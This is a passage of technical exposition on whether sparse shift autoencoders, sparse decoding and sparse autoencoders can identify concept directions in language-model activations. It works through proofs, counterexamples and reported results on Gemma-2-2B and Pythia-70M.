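Suppose β equals the average number of concepts that really change. The true solution meets this bound and has zero error, so every optimal solution has zero error too, and its code can't have more non-zero entries on average than the true shifts do.

Take a dataset in which half of the pairs change only colour and half change only tone. The true code has one non-zero entry in every pair, so β = 1. The rival from the earlier steering example has

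$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^{-1}\delta=\begin{pmatrix}\delta_1-\delta_2\\ \delta_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A change of colour gives the code (δ₁, 0), which has one non-zero entry, and a change of tone gives (−δ₂, δ₂), which has two. The average is 1.5 non-zero entries, so the bound excludes the rival, even though the rival reconstructs every difference perfectly.

The general proof is a more careful version of this count. Let $N_j$ be the set of concepts that contribute to entry j of the learned code, and let S be the set that changes in a given pair. If S contains none of the concepts in $N_j$, the entry is zero. If S contains at least one of them, the entry is a weighted sum of continuous quantities and is non-zero with probability one. Hence

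$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert L^{-1}\delta\rVert_0=\sum_j P(S\cap N_j\neq\varnothing).$$

Because $L^{-1}$ is invertible, we can order the entries so that concept j always contributes to entry j. Entry j is then non-zero at least as often as concept j changes. If we add this up over all entries, the learned code has at least as many non-zero entries on average as the true one. By the bound, it also has at most as many. So the two averages are equal, and entry j is non-zero only when concept j changes.

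If another concept i contributed to entry j, i could never change while j stayed fixed. Under the fourth condition, however, i does change while j stays fixed in some pairs. Each entry therefore depends on exactly one concept, which is permutation-scaling identifiability. The decoder's columns are then the columns of $A_V$, up to order and scale, and an engineer can use each as a steering vector for one concept.

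By the same calculation, mixing concept i into the entry for j and leaving the rest of the code unchanged raises the average count by the probability that i changes while j does not. For the rival above, this margin is 0.5, because only tone changes in half of the pairs. If tone changed alone in 1% of pairs, the rival's average would be 1.01 instead of 1.5. The theorem would still hold for unlimited data, but 1.01 would be hard to distinguish from 1 in a sample of a few hundred pairs.

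### Concepts that always change together

If colour and tone change in every pair, the true code has two non-zero entries and β = 2. Every code satisfies this bound because it has only two entries. If the shifts span both dimensions, the data still determine the two concepts up to an invertible matrix.

The outcome is different with three concepts that change two at a time, where a third of the pairs change colour and tone, a third colour and shape, and a third tone and shape. No pair isolates a concept, but each concept stays fixed in the pairs that change the other two, so the fourth condition holds. We can check this with the rival code (δ₁ − δ₂, δ₂, δ₃). It has two non-zero entries when colour and tone change, two when colour and shape change, and three when tone and shape change. It therefore averages about 2.33 non-zero entries, while the true code averages 2.

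The word "sparse" is therefore slightly misleading, because 99 out of 100 concepts could change in every pair, provided that each concept stays fixed in some pairs.

When the fourth condition fails, the proof still shows that concept i can affect the entry for another concept j only if i never changes without j. Suppose that some pairs change colour alone, others change colour and tone, and none change tone alone. The entry for tone must contain no colour, because colour does change without tone, but the entry for colour may contain some tone. The code (δ₁ − δ₂, δ₂) mixes the concepts in this way and has the same number of non-zero entries as the true code.

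This is the same rival as in the steering example, so an analyst with these pairs could detect tone without error but could not rely on the steering vector for tone. For colour, the analyst could rely on the steering vector but could not detect the concept without error.

Lachapelle and colleagues conjectured that their theorem's guarantee would weaken in roughly this way, leaving some groups of factors entangled. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, had already proved a related result for factors that influence one another over time or respond to observed actions. In that setting, the graph of influences determines which factors remain entangled.

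### On/off concepts

For text, the fifth condition may be the most doubtful of the five. Suppose colour and tone are on/off concepts, so their shifts, δ₁ and δ₂, are each +1, −1 or 0. Each concept changes alone in 20% of pairs, and both change in the remaining 60%. If we replace the true code with the half-sum (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 and the half-difference (δ₁ − δ₂)/2, one of these is always zero when both concepts change.

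| Pairs | Share | Non-zero entries, true code | Non-zero entries, half-sum and half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only colour changes | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Only tone changes | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Both change | 60% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The wrong code reconstructs every difference and easily meets the bound. Its steering vectors are the sum and the difference of the columns for colour and tone, so an engineer who added the sum to a cold description of a grey frame would make it both warmer and pinker. The other four conditions all hold, and more data would not correct the error.

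With two on/off concepts, colour and tone, there are four kinds of change: colour alone, tone alone, both in the same direction, and both in opposite directions. Each entry of a code is a weighted sum of δ₁ and δ₂, and a given choice of weights makes it zero for at most one of the four kinds. The two entries cannot be zero for the same kind, since they would then be multiples of each other. The true code's entries are zero for the two kinds of single change, so it is the only code that meets the bound (up to order and scale) if and only if each kind of single change is more common than either kind of joint change.

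Lachapelle and colleagues knew of the problem and gave their own numerical counterexample for weights that take finitely many values. Joshi and colleagues also list finite sets of shifts among the distributions that violate their assumption.

An exact relation between continuous shifts causes the same problem. In the shop where tone follows colour, every change of product gives a shift of the form (t, 0.8t), so the combination δ₂ − 0.8δ₁ is always zero. If the other pairs change tone alone, the sparsest code represents colour and the part of tone that colour does not explain. Its vector for "colour" is then the column for colour plus 0.8 times the column for tone. This vector changes tone as well as colour, which might suit someone who wants to imitate a change of product.

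Constant shifts are also a problem because the autoencoder has constant terms, which the proof omits. If every pair switched on the same concept by the same amount, all the differences would be the same vector. The decoder could then reproduce that vector from its constant term, with a code of all zeros, and learn no steering vector.

Many obvious concepts in real texts are discrete, such as the language of a sentence, the grammatical gender of a noun, or whether an answer is a refusal, but the activations may still represent them by degree. If activations are linear in the log probabilities of concepts, as Liu, Gong and colleagues argue, strongly and mildly worded descriptions would differ in degree, and the shifts between pairs would vary in size.

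A little variation in the shifts does not help much, however. If they are close to ±1 but not exact, the half-difference is close to zero but not equal to it. An exact count of nonzero entries would then rule out the wrong code, but gradient descent cannot minimise such a count. Joshi and colleagues therefore train with a bound on the sum of absolute values, to which a tiny entry adds very little. Suppose that the columns for colour and tone are perpendicular with length 1, and that the decoder's columns must also have length 1. For shifts of exactly ±1, the average sum is then 1.6 for the true code and about 1.41 for the wrong one, and slight variation in the shifts would still leave the wrong code with the lower sum.

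### Pairing texts at random

The theorem would be most useful if any two texts made an acceptable pair, and Joshi and colleagues say they do. They suggest drawing two prompts uniformly from an existing dataset, and an earlier version of their paper proposed pairing social media posts with their replies. Such pairs would be very easy to collect, but using them makes several of the theorem's conditions less likely to hold.

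Random pairing enlarges V. A concept cancels only if it is the same in both texts of every pair, so V now includes every concept that varies in the dataset. V may then contain more concepts than z has dimensions, which would violate the second condition and bring back the problem that taking differences was supposed to avoid.

The fourth and fifth conditions are also hard to satisfy together. If concepts have continuous distributions, two texts chosen independently will almost always differ in every one of them, so the bound excludes nothing. If concepts are on/off, random texts agree on them often enough, but the shifts are not continuous.

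On/off concepts can sometimes be recovered despite this. Suppose colour and tone are independent and each is evenly split between its two values. A random pair then has a 25% chance each of differing in colour alone, in tone alone, and in both. When both change, they switch in the same direction half the time and in opposite directions the other half. Each single change is therefore twice as common as either kind of joint change, so the true code is the sparsest.

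Correlation can reverse the result. In the catalogue from the background section, 70% of the warm descriptions and 30% of the cold ones concerned pink products. If half of the descriptions are warm, random pairs divide as follows:

| Change | Share of random pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Colour alone | 21% |
| Tone alone | 21% |
| Both, in the same direction | 24.5% |
| Both, in opposite directions | 4.5% |

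Joint changes in the same direction are now the most common kind of change. The true code averages 1 non-zero entry, while the code (δ₁ − δ₂, δ₂) averages 0.965 and therefore meets the bound. Its steering vector for tone is the tone column plus the whole colour column, whereas the labelled difference of means for the same catalogue contained only 0.4 of the colour column. The theorem does not assume independent concepts, and for continuous shifts it does not need to. For on/off concepts in random pairs, a moderate correlation is enough to make the guarantee fail.

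The number of changes also grows quickly with the number of concepts. With 30 independent, evenly split on/off concepts, two random texts differ in 15 of them on average, and fewer than one pair in two million differs in two or fewer. A social media post and its reply share a topic, but probably not much else. The example of three concepts showed that identification can still be possible when many concepts change, but we can no longer assume that a pair isolates a few of them.

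Random pairing suits concepts that are absent from most texts and vary in degree where they are present. Two random texts will often both lack such a concept, so its shift is exactly zero, and otherwise the shift has a continuous size. But assuming that concepts behave this way comes close to assuming that only a few are active in any one text. In that case the concept values are already sparse, and subtracting two sparse vectors usually gives a less sparse one.

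Deliberate edits are safer. A translator can change the language of a product description, and an editor can soften its tone, without changing which product it describes. The analyst still doesn't have to record which concepts each edit changed, but someone has to make sure that the edits don't all change the same combination of concepts.

### An unknown level of sparsity

The proof sets the bound β to the average number of concepts that change, which nobody knows for real text. The bound can be somewhat too high and still work. In the dataset where colour and tone alternate in changing, any value from 1 up to but not including 1.5 excludes all mixed codes. When tone changes alone in only 1% of pairs, the upper limit falls to 1.01.

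If the five conditions hold, reconstruction error will reveal a bound that is too low, because no code can then reconstruct every difference. It won't reveal a bound that is too high, since mixed codes also have zero error. With ideal data, an analyst could therefore lower β until the reconstruction began to fail and stop just before that point. However, this method requires continuous shifts. In the on/off example, the analyst would pass the true value of 1.6 without noticing and stop at 1.4, which gives the half-sum and half-difference as the answer.

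Joshi and colleagues instead choose β and the learning rate by agreement between training runs. For each setting, they train with five random seeds, compute the MCC between every two runs, and take the median. They prefer settings with a high median among those that reconstruct the data reasonably well, and report that these settings typically also match the known concepts better. This is sensible when there are no labels, but agreement between runs measures statistical, not structural, identifiability. In the on/off example, all five runs could find the half-sum and half-difference, and the median would be 1.

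## Sparse shift autoencoders tested on language models

The sparse shift theorem assumes unlimited data, a code with exactly one entry per varying concept, and a bound on the number of non-zero entries. Joshi and colleagues could not fully meet any of these requirements when they tested the method on two open language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The method did better on pairs of words than on behaviours such as refusal. One result also counts against the idea that better identifiability means better steering.

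### The method as built

For each pair of texts, Joshi and colleagues take the final-layer activations at the last token and subtract one from the other. The encoder r and decoder q are then

$$r(\tilde z-z)=W_e(\tilde z-z-b_d)+b_e,\qquad q(s)=W_d\,s+b_d.$$

The entries of the code s can be negative because a concept can change in either direction. The columns of $W_d$ are the candidate steering vectors. The code has as many entries as the activation, 2,304 for Gemma and 512 for Pythia.

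The theorem limits the number of nonzero entries, but Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the entries' absolute values (an ℓ1 constraint). Halving every entry and doubling every decoder column would halve this sum without changing the reconstruction or the number of nonzero entries. To prevent this, they rescale the columns to a fixed length at every step. They also normalise the encoder's output within each batch.

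An ordinary SAE penalty keeps shrinking entries towards zero no matter how sparse the code already is. A constraint increases the penalty on large entries only while the average exceeds the bound. Reconstruction error was close to zero on every dataset, so it gives little evidence about which code is right.

### What the datasets can test

The simplest datasets consist of word pairs, about 100 to 200 in each.

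| Dataset | Example | Concepts meant to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A household object in English and French | 1 |
| Gender | "king", "queen" | 1 |
| Language and gender | "Widow", "Veuf" (French for widower) | 2, alone or together |
| Correlated translations | "Teacher", "Enseignant" (French); "Engineer", "Ingenieur" (German) | 2, one per pair |

The others use longer texts: TruthfulQA questions with a false and a true answer, examples of sycophancy and refusal, and biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset.

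A dataset in which only one concept varies can show whether a wide code keeps that concept in one entry. This is useful, but it cannot test the theorem's main claim, that the method separates concepts.

The correlated translations are also less demanding than their name suggests. No pair changes both concepts, which is the easiest case for the theorem. They are presumably difficult because both changes translate from English, so their vectors point in similar directions.

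The dataset with language and gender contains equal numbers of pairs that change only language, only gender, or both. In all four joint changes that Joshi and colleagues print, the French word is the masculine one. If that were true of the whole dataset, each single change would be as common as the joint change, and counting non-zero entries could not distinguish the true code from two mixed ones. The sum of absolute values would do better. If the true code's columns are perpendicular and all columns have length 1, this sum averages 1.33 for the true code and 1.61 for the mixed ones.

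### Recovery scores

On Gemma, the sparse shift autoencoder reached an MCC of 0.90 on the correlated translations, while GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text, reached 0.58. On refusal, they scored 0.62 and 0.61, a difference within the error. A supervised linear probe reached 0.90 on refusal and 1.00 on sycophancy.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.58 reflects both the method and the training data, since GemmaScope was not trained on these pairs. The Pythia results help separate the two effects, because Joshi and colleagues also trained three kinds of SAE on the same texts. The fourth column shows the best of those three, and the ± figures show the spread.

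| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Pretrained SAE | Best SAE trained on the same texts | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Language and gender | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Correlated translations | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.71 |
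| Sycophancy | 0.43 ± 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 ± 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | 0.48 ± 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.46 ± 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.79 ± 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.95 |

The sparse shift autoencoder's large lead over a pretrained SAE on correlated translations disappears on Pythia, where the gap on all four word datasets is about 0.01. Its lead over SAEs trained on the same texts remains, at 0.71 to 0.55. That comparison is not quite equal, because the SAEs are trained on single activations, without information about which texts form a pair, and a hundred or so pairs is very little data for an SAE.

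The probe scores show that a low MCC need not mean the model lacks a linear representation of the concept. A probe trained with labels easily reads refusal from Gemma's activations, but the unsupervised method doesn't isolate it. I am less sure about sycophancy on Pythia, because a model with 70 million parameters probably represents sycophancy poorly, and the probe may have found a surface cue in the examples.

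It is also not entirely clear what the scores measure. When the true concepts are unknown, Joshi and colleagues compute the MCC between training runs, and their workshop poster describes it as a comparison between the decoders of any two learned models. But a pretrained SAE has no second run, so its score presumably comes from a comparison with labels, in which case the other scores in the table would too.

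An earlier version of the paper, which used Llama-3.1-8B, did compare runs. With language and gender varying, agreement between runs was 0.99 for the sparse shift autoencoder and 0.94 for the same network without the sparsity constraint. Evidently, a network can produce similar results across runs even without a guarantee against mixing. The difference grew when Joshi and colleagues first multiplied the activations by a dense invertible matrix. Agreement stayed at 0.99 with the constraint but fell to 0.80 without it. On the correlated translations, agreement without the constraint fell from 0.93 to 0.63. This is better evidence that the sparsity constraint helps, because multiplying by such a matrix does not affect the theorem's guarantee.

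The hardest dataset in that version used phrases such as "purple toroidal shoe", with ten possible values each for colour, shape and object. Joshi and colleagues counted every contrast between two values of the same attribute as a concept, which gives 3 × 45 = 135 concepts. Agreement was 0.91 with the constraint and 0.66 without it. However, the theorem does not cover this result if each value has its own vector. The step from green to blue is then the sum of the steps from green to pink and from pink to blue, so ten colours give only nine independent steps. The same holds for shapes and objects, so the 135 columns span at most 27 dimensions, which violates the theorem's second condition.

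The method worked in its cleanest test, which used synthetic data that satisfied its assumptions. Joshi and colleagues drew continuous shifts, mixed them with a dense matrix and compared the learned shifts with the true ones. The MCC was 0.999 with three or four concepts, and 0.993 with ten concepts of which up to seven changed at once. Without the sparsity constraint, it was between 0.77 and 0.87.

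### Steering tests

Joshi and colleagues tested steering on held-out pairs of texts that differ in one concept. They added a learned column to the first text's activation and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the second text's activation. On both Gemma and Pythia, their vectors brought the activation closer to the target than the alternatives did, with the clearest advantage on correlated translations.

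A vector for translating English to French, learned from words for occupations, also moved English words for household objects towards their French translations. This suggests that the vector is largely independent of the kind of word, as the linear representation hypothesis requires.

However, cosine similarity can be high even when steering has a large side effect, so small differences between methods may matter. In the earlier steering example, the rival's vector moved the activation to (6,2) instead of (5,2), but the cosine similarity between those two is 0.998. Even the unsteered activation, (4,1), has a similarity of 0.991 to (5,2).

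The test on generated text used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma and a gender vector learned from Bias in Bios. Joshi and colleagues gave the model openings about people in various occupations and counted pronouns in the continuations. For "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to", the totals over three continuations were:

| Steering strength | Male pronouns | Female pronouns |
|---|---|---|
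| None | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |

The vector clearly affects the output, but perhaps only in a shallow way. Apart from a rescaling step, adding a vector v to the final-layer activation changes the score of each token y by a fixed multiple of v·g(y), regardless of the text. A vector that favours "she" and "her" would therefore produce these counts without changing anything the model has computed about the physicist.

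At strength 5, one continuation had a physicist working late to "sheathe the sun in silence", then called the physicist "he" in the next sentence. In another, a chief executive "sheathed her knife" and was then also called "he". The model presumably chose the odd verb because it starts with "she". Another continuation switched to Japanese and began with the word for "she", so the vector seems to favour female pronouns in more than one language. Pronoun counts also don't measure whether the vector changed anything besides gender.

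Joshi and colleagues also tested other layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Cosine similarity was highest at the last of the 32 layers, lower just before it, and almost as high around layers 13 to 15. Steering in those middle layers would leave more layers after the intervention for the model to use the changed concept, but the theoretical support for linearity is weaker there.

### A wider code steers better

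Joshi and colleagues also compared codes of the width that the theorem requires with wider ones, and found that the MCC fell sharply:

| Dataset | Code width equals number of concepts | Wider code |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.990 | 0.761 |
| Gender | 0.991 | 0.720 |
| Language and gender | 0.990 | 0.700 |
| Correlated translations | 0.990 | 0.753 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.932 | 0.691 |

Yet the wider codes gave higher cosine similarities in the steering test on every dataset. The earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, that higher MCC went with better steering, and the paper's case for identifiability depends on that link. Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC alone is not enough to compare models, and say it is unclear whether the drop in MCC reflects more mixing.

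To three decimals, the scores for the narrow code equal the earlier agreement between runs on the remixed Llama activations, so they probably measure agreement as well. A wider code could then score lower even if its entry for language were as good as before, because extra entries that correspond to nothing stable would lower the average. Real word pairs also differ in more than the intended concept, for example in length or formality. A one-entry code has to combine all these differences in one vector, while a wider code can put some of them in other entries.

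A less welcome explanation is memorisation. With fewer pairs than entries, the encoder can use a separate entry for each pair, and the decoder can store that pair's difference as the matching column. This solution reconstructs the training data perfectly with one non-zero entry per pair. If the columns have length 1 and we ignore the constant terms, it also has the lowest possible sum of absolute values, because the absolute values of the weights must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild. The constraint would then favour storing pairs over separating concepts.

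Nobody has shown that training finds this solution. But the difference between one English word and its French translation is a passable steering vector, and with hundreds of columns to choose from, at least one is likely to fit the target well. A larger dataset, with many more pairs than entries, would rule this explanation out.

Joshi and colleagues add that labels such as "gender" may not match the concepts a model represents, since one label could correspond to two concepts in the model. They also say the method needs further evaluation before researchers use it in AI safety work.

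### Later tests

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025), which shares two authors with the original paper, reports a larger test on the same two models. The test used about 382,000 generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and varied how often some concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. Sparse shift autoencoders had the best or nearly the best MCC among the unsupervised methods. On Pythia they beat SAEs pretrained on natural text, but on Gemma they did not, the reverse of the pattern for correlated translations. Probes did much better than all the unsupervised methods until the correlation reached about 0.9.

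The MCC of the sparse shift autoencoders stayed level even at a correlation of 1, and Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this. That explanation seems wrong if the training pairs came from the same sentences, because two properties that always occur together also change together, which violates the theorem's fourth condition. Their version of the MCC may partly hide the problem, because it picks the best feature for each concept separately and can match one blended feature to two concepts.

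Mueller and colleagues also steered with the feature that correlated best with each concept. This often changed several concepts at once, even though most features were sensitive to only one. They concluded that correlational scores cannot establish that steering is selective, which fits the result on code width.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, kept training on differences but changed much of the design. They match each token's activation in one dataset with its nearest neighbour in another and use a small code. They also drop the decoder's constant term, which in the original design could absorb a shift that all pairs share, such as when every pair goes from English to French.

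Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the method to an "unsafe" steering vector, the average difference between responses rated unsafe and safe. The vector contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. They do not claim to disentangle concepts in the strict sense, and they rely on language models to judge which columns to keep. Their result is evidence that differences are useful training data, but it does not test the identifiability theorem.

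## Sparse decoding and sparse codes

Researchers who have neither labels nor paired texts can still rule out mixed concepts by assuming that the mixing function or the concept values are sparse. Sparse decoding means that each coordinate of the activation depends on only a few concepts, so most entries in each row of the mixing matrix A are zero. Sparse codes mean that only a few concepts are active in any one text, so most of the concept values in c are zero.

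Neither sparse decoding nor sparse codes implies the other. Every product description has some colour and some tone, so neither value needs to be zero and the code isn't sparse, yet decoding could still be sparse because one coordinate of the activation might depend on colour alone. A model could also have sparse codes without sparse decoding if it represented thousands of rare concepts, with ten active in a typical text, and spread each one over every coordinate. In the framework of Squires and Ravikumar, sparse decoding restricts the mixing functions, and sparse codes restrict the concept distributions.

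### Coordinates that depend on one concept

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, proved that sparse decoding can separate concepts even when the mixing is nonlinear. If z is the observed vector, their model for its j-th coordinate is

$$z_j = f_j(w_j\odot c)+\text{noise},$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $w_j$ has one weight per concept, and a weight of zero keeps that concept out of coordinate j. A neural network supplies the functions $f_j$, and training pushes most of the weights towards zero. The concepts follow a joint Gaussian distribution and may be correlated.

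The theorem relies on anchors, which are coordinates that depend on only one concept. Each concept needs at least two anchors that depend on it through the same function. The analyst does not have to know which coordinates are anchors.

The steering example shows why anchors matter. Its coordinates are $z_1 = c_1 + c_2$ and $z_2 = c_2$, so tone has an anchor and colour has none. Sparse decoding cannot exclude the rival matrix with columns (1,0) and (2,1), because its only zero is in the same place as the true matrix's. Adding a third coordinate, $z_3 = c_1$, excludes this rival, because $c_1$ is a combination of both of the rival's concepts.

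One anchor per concept is still not enough, though. Consider a different rival, with $r_1 = c_1 + c_2$ and $r_2 = c_2$:

| Coordinates | In terms of the true concepts | In terms of the rival's concepts |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | c₁ + c₂ | r₁ |
| z₂ and its copy z₄ | c₂ | r₂ |
| z₃ and its copy z₅ | c₁ | r₁ − r₂ |

With only the first three coordinates, this rival has one anchor for each of its concepts, as does the true explanation. The two copies distinguish the two explanations, because colour and tone now have two anchors each while $r_1$ still has only one.

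The argument is much the same for nonlinear functions. If a coordinate equals f(c₁) under the true explanation and f′(r₁) under a rival, then f(c₁) = f′(r₁). If both functions are invertible, r₁ is a function of c₁ alone, with no tone mixed in. The theorem therefore recovers the concepts up to their order and an invertible function applied to each.

Moran and colleagues use covariances to find the anchors. Two anchors for the same concept should have a higher covariance with each other than either has with any other coordinate. This requires each concept's variance to exceed its covariance with every other concept. They give an example where this fails, a collection of news articles in which every sports article also discusses politics. The mixed coordinates must also be fairly weak. If colour and tone have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, two colour anchors have a covariance of 1, but a colour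 anchor and $z_1$ have a covariance of 1.6, so this example breaks the rule.

*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) proposes a test that handles such cases. It looks for coordinates whose rows in the correlation matrix are parallel, which should be true only of anchors for the same concept. The two anchors need to match only up to a constant factor, but each must rise or fall steadily with the concept.

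The main illustration in the original paper happens to need that relaxation. It has two concepts with correlation 0.6 and seven coordinates:

$$\big(c_1,\ 2c_1,\ 3c_1^2,\ 4c_2,\ 5c_2,\ 6\sin c_2,\ 7c_1c_2\big).$$

The anchors $c_1$ and $2c_1$ differ by a factor of two, so they do not satisfy the original condition. Moran and colleagues allowed for five concepts, and the method still set the weights of three to zero and recovered the other two. An ordinary variational autoencoder recovered the second concept fairly well but not the first. When they repeated the test with other correlations, recovery remained steady for correlations up to about 0.4 and then declined. A method that assumes sparse codes did worse than the ordinary autoencoder, probably because the concept values here are almost never zero.

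Sparse decoding makes sense only if each coordinate of the data means the same thing in every sample. Genes and word counts meet this condition, but pixels don't, because the same position shows different things in different pictures. Moran and colleagues fitted a model to about 10,000 abstracts of scientific papers, represented by counts of 500 words. The top words for one of the concepts they found were "task", "policy", "planning", "heuristic" and "decision".

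### Rotating the residual stream

Whether a concept has an anchor in an activation depends on the choice of basis, because one can rotate the residual stream and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing the model's behaviour, as explained in the background. This is true even though the same weights are applied to coordinate 517 in every text, which makes an activation seem like a better case than an image. A rotation R turns each activation z into Rz, and the concept matrix becomes RA. If two concepts lie on separate axes, a rotation by 45 degrees makes both coordinates depend on both concepts. The rotated network then has no anchor for either concept, although it computes the same function as the original, which has one for each.

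Normalisation limits this freedom slightly. Many models divide the activation by its size, which a rotation preserves, and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which one can absorb into the next weight matrix. An older version also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which allows only rotations that leave one particular direction fixed.

So the architecture gives almost no reason to expect anchors. Training might, because Adam, the usual optimiser, scales the update to each weight separately, so training with it is not invariant to rotation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) offers some evidence of what happens in practice, from 12-layer models with 125 million parameters.

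Oskin aligned two models that differed only in their random seed, using the vectors that score output tokens. Their directions for intermediate concepts were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as for a random orientation. The same measurement within a single model gave about 20 degrees, so the task evidently does not fix these directions. The result is less informative about anchors, because two models that each represented every concept with its own coordinate would probably also be about 90 degrees apart if those coordinates differed between the models.

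Some of Oskin's measurements, however, show that the normalisation step resists dense rotations, which mix all the coordinates. Rescaling and shifting each coordinate separately nearly undid a rotation that only swaps coordinates and flips signs, leaving a relative error of 0.05. For a dense rotation, the error was 0.34. But this test did not let the neighbouring weight matrices adjust, and they can compensate for most of the rotation.

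Training can also impose a basis. Oskin chose a random basis and penalised correlations between coordinates in it during training. In seven of eight runs, squared correlations were 3 to 28 times lower in that basis than in comparison bases. Accuracy on a word-prediction test was unchanged, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. This suggests engineers could build models with meaningful coordinates, although uncorrelated coordinates can still mix concepts, as in the earlier example of the rotated square. The models are also small and may be unusual, since four of nine ordinary training runs in this setup failed.

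This evidence gives no good reason to assume sparse decoding in the residual stream. The units inside an MLP are more promising, but the theorem requires two units for each concept that respond only to that concept, and many MLP units respond to several concepts.

Token scores may be a better place to look for anchors. They are inner products of activations with output vectors, so rotating both together does not change them. In the model of text that Jiang and co-authors proposed, if all concepts are independent, the log odds of "king" against "queen" depend only on gender. These log odds are then one anchor for gender, and the log odds of "man" against "woman" are another.

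### When a sparse code is unique

Sparse codes avoid the rotation problem. Suppose z = Ds, where the columns of D are dictionary atoms and s is the code. Then Rz = (RD)s, so rotating z rotates the atoms but leaves the code unchanged.

The harder question is whether an activation has only one sparse code. Take the atoms (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2. If a code may use just one atom, the point (1,1) has a single code, √2 times the third atom. If it may use two, the sum of the first two atoms is equally valid. The point (2,1) has three codes with two atoms each:

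$$\begin{aligned}(2,1) &= 2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1)\\ &= 1\,(1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}\\ &= -1\,(0,1) + 2\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}.\end{aligned}$$

These atoms differ only in length from the columns for colour, shape and tone in the earlier example with more concepts than dimensions. In that example, a round, pink, cold description and a square, grey, warm one both had the activation (1,1). A penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values would choose the code for "warm", whose sum is 1.41, over the other code, whose sum is 2, regardless of which description the activation came from.

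The classical theory of dictionary learning asks how far apart the atoms must be to prevent this. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length 1. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, restate a standard result from 2005: every code with at most k active atoms is unique if

$$k < \frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right).$$

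The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active atoms, give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D maps it to zero.
2. Collect the inner products between the atoms involved in a matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, and every other entry is at most μ in size.
3. Each row has at most 2k − 1 such entries, so by a theorem of Gershgorin the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ.
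4. The condition on k makes this positive. The atoms are then linearly independent, and no combination of them with non-zero weights can equal zero.

In the example μ = 0.71, so the bound is 1.2 and guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one atom.

SAEs on language models are well outside this guarantee. The Welch bound limits how far apart a given number of vectors can be in a given space. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, coherence cannot fall below about 0.033, so the theorem can cover at most 15 active atoms. A typical SAE of that size uses 40. Its codes may still be unique, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

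A weaker requirement is the restricted isometry property, which says that D roughly preserves the length of sparse codes:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert s\rVert^2 \le \lVert Ds\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert s\rVert^2.$$

If this holds with δ below 1 for every s with at most 2k non-zero entries, D cannot map the difference between two distinct codes with k active atoms to zero, so such codes are unique. The three atoms fail this condition, since the code (1, 1, −√2) has length 2 and D maps it to zero. Checking the condition directly is infeasible for a large dictionary, because with k = 40 and 4,096 atoms there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms.

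### The same dictionary with different codes

Both conditions assume the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn it. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues prove that two training runs can learn the same dictionary and still produce different codes.

The construction places extra atoms in a plane that two other atoms already span. In the smallest case, the dictionary contains (1,0), (0,1), (2,1)/√5 and (1,2)/√5. Either the first two atoms or the last two can represent every point in the plane. For example, (1,1) has the codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75). One run could always use the first pair and another run the second. The two runs would then have the same dictionary and no reconstruction error, but would never activate the same atoms.

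This dictionary is unusual. In the general version, all the atoms lie in a k-dimensional space, where k is the number of active atoms, and no useful SAE has a dictionary like that. The theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary is not sufficient, but it doesn't show that real dictionaries fail in this way.

Nelson and colleagues get a positive result by weakening the isometry condition so that it depends on the data. They draw two inputs independently, take all the atoms that are active in either, and require D to roughly preserve the length of codes on those atoms. D no longer has to do this for combinations of atoms that never occur, so the guarantee covers only inputs like those in the training data.

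Their theorem considers two SAEs that satisfy this condition and reconstruct almost every input to within a small error. Two more assumptions concern the codes:

- **Richness:** two independent codes must sometimes share atom i and no other atom. For any two different atoms i and j, one code must sometimes contain i and another j while the two share nothing.
- **Diversity:** among inputs that activate the same set of atoms, the sizes of the entries must vary enough to fill a region with positive volume.

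The two dictionaries then agree approximately, up to order and sign, and so do the codes. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

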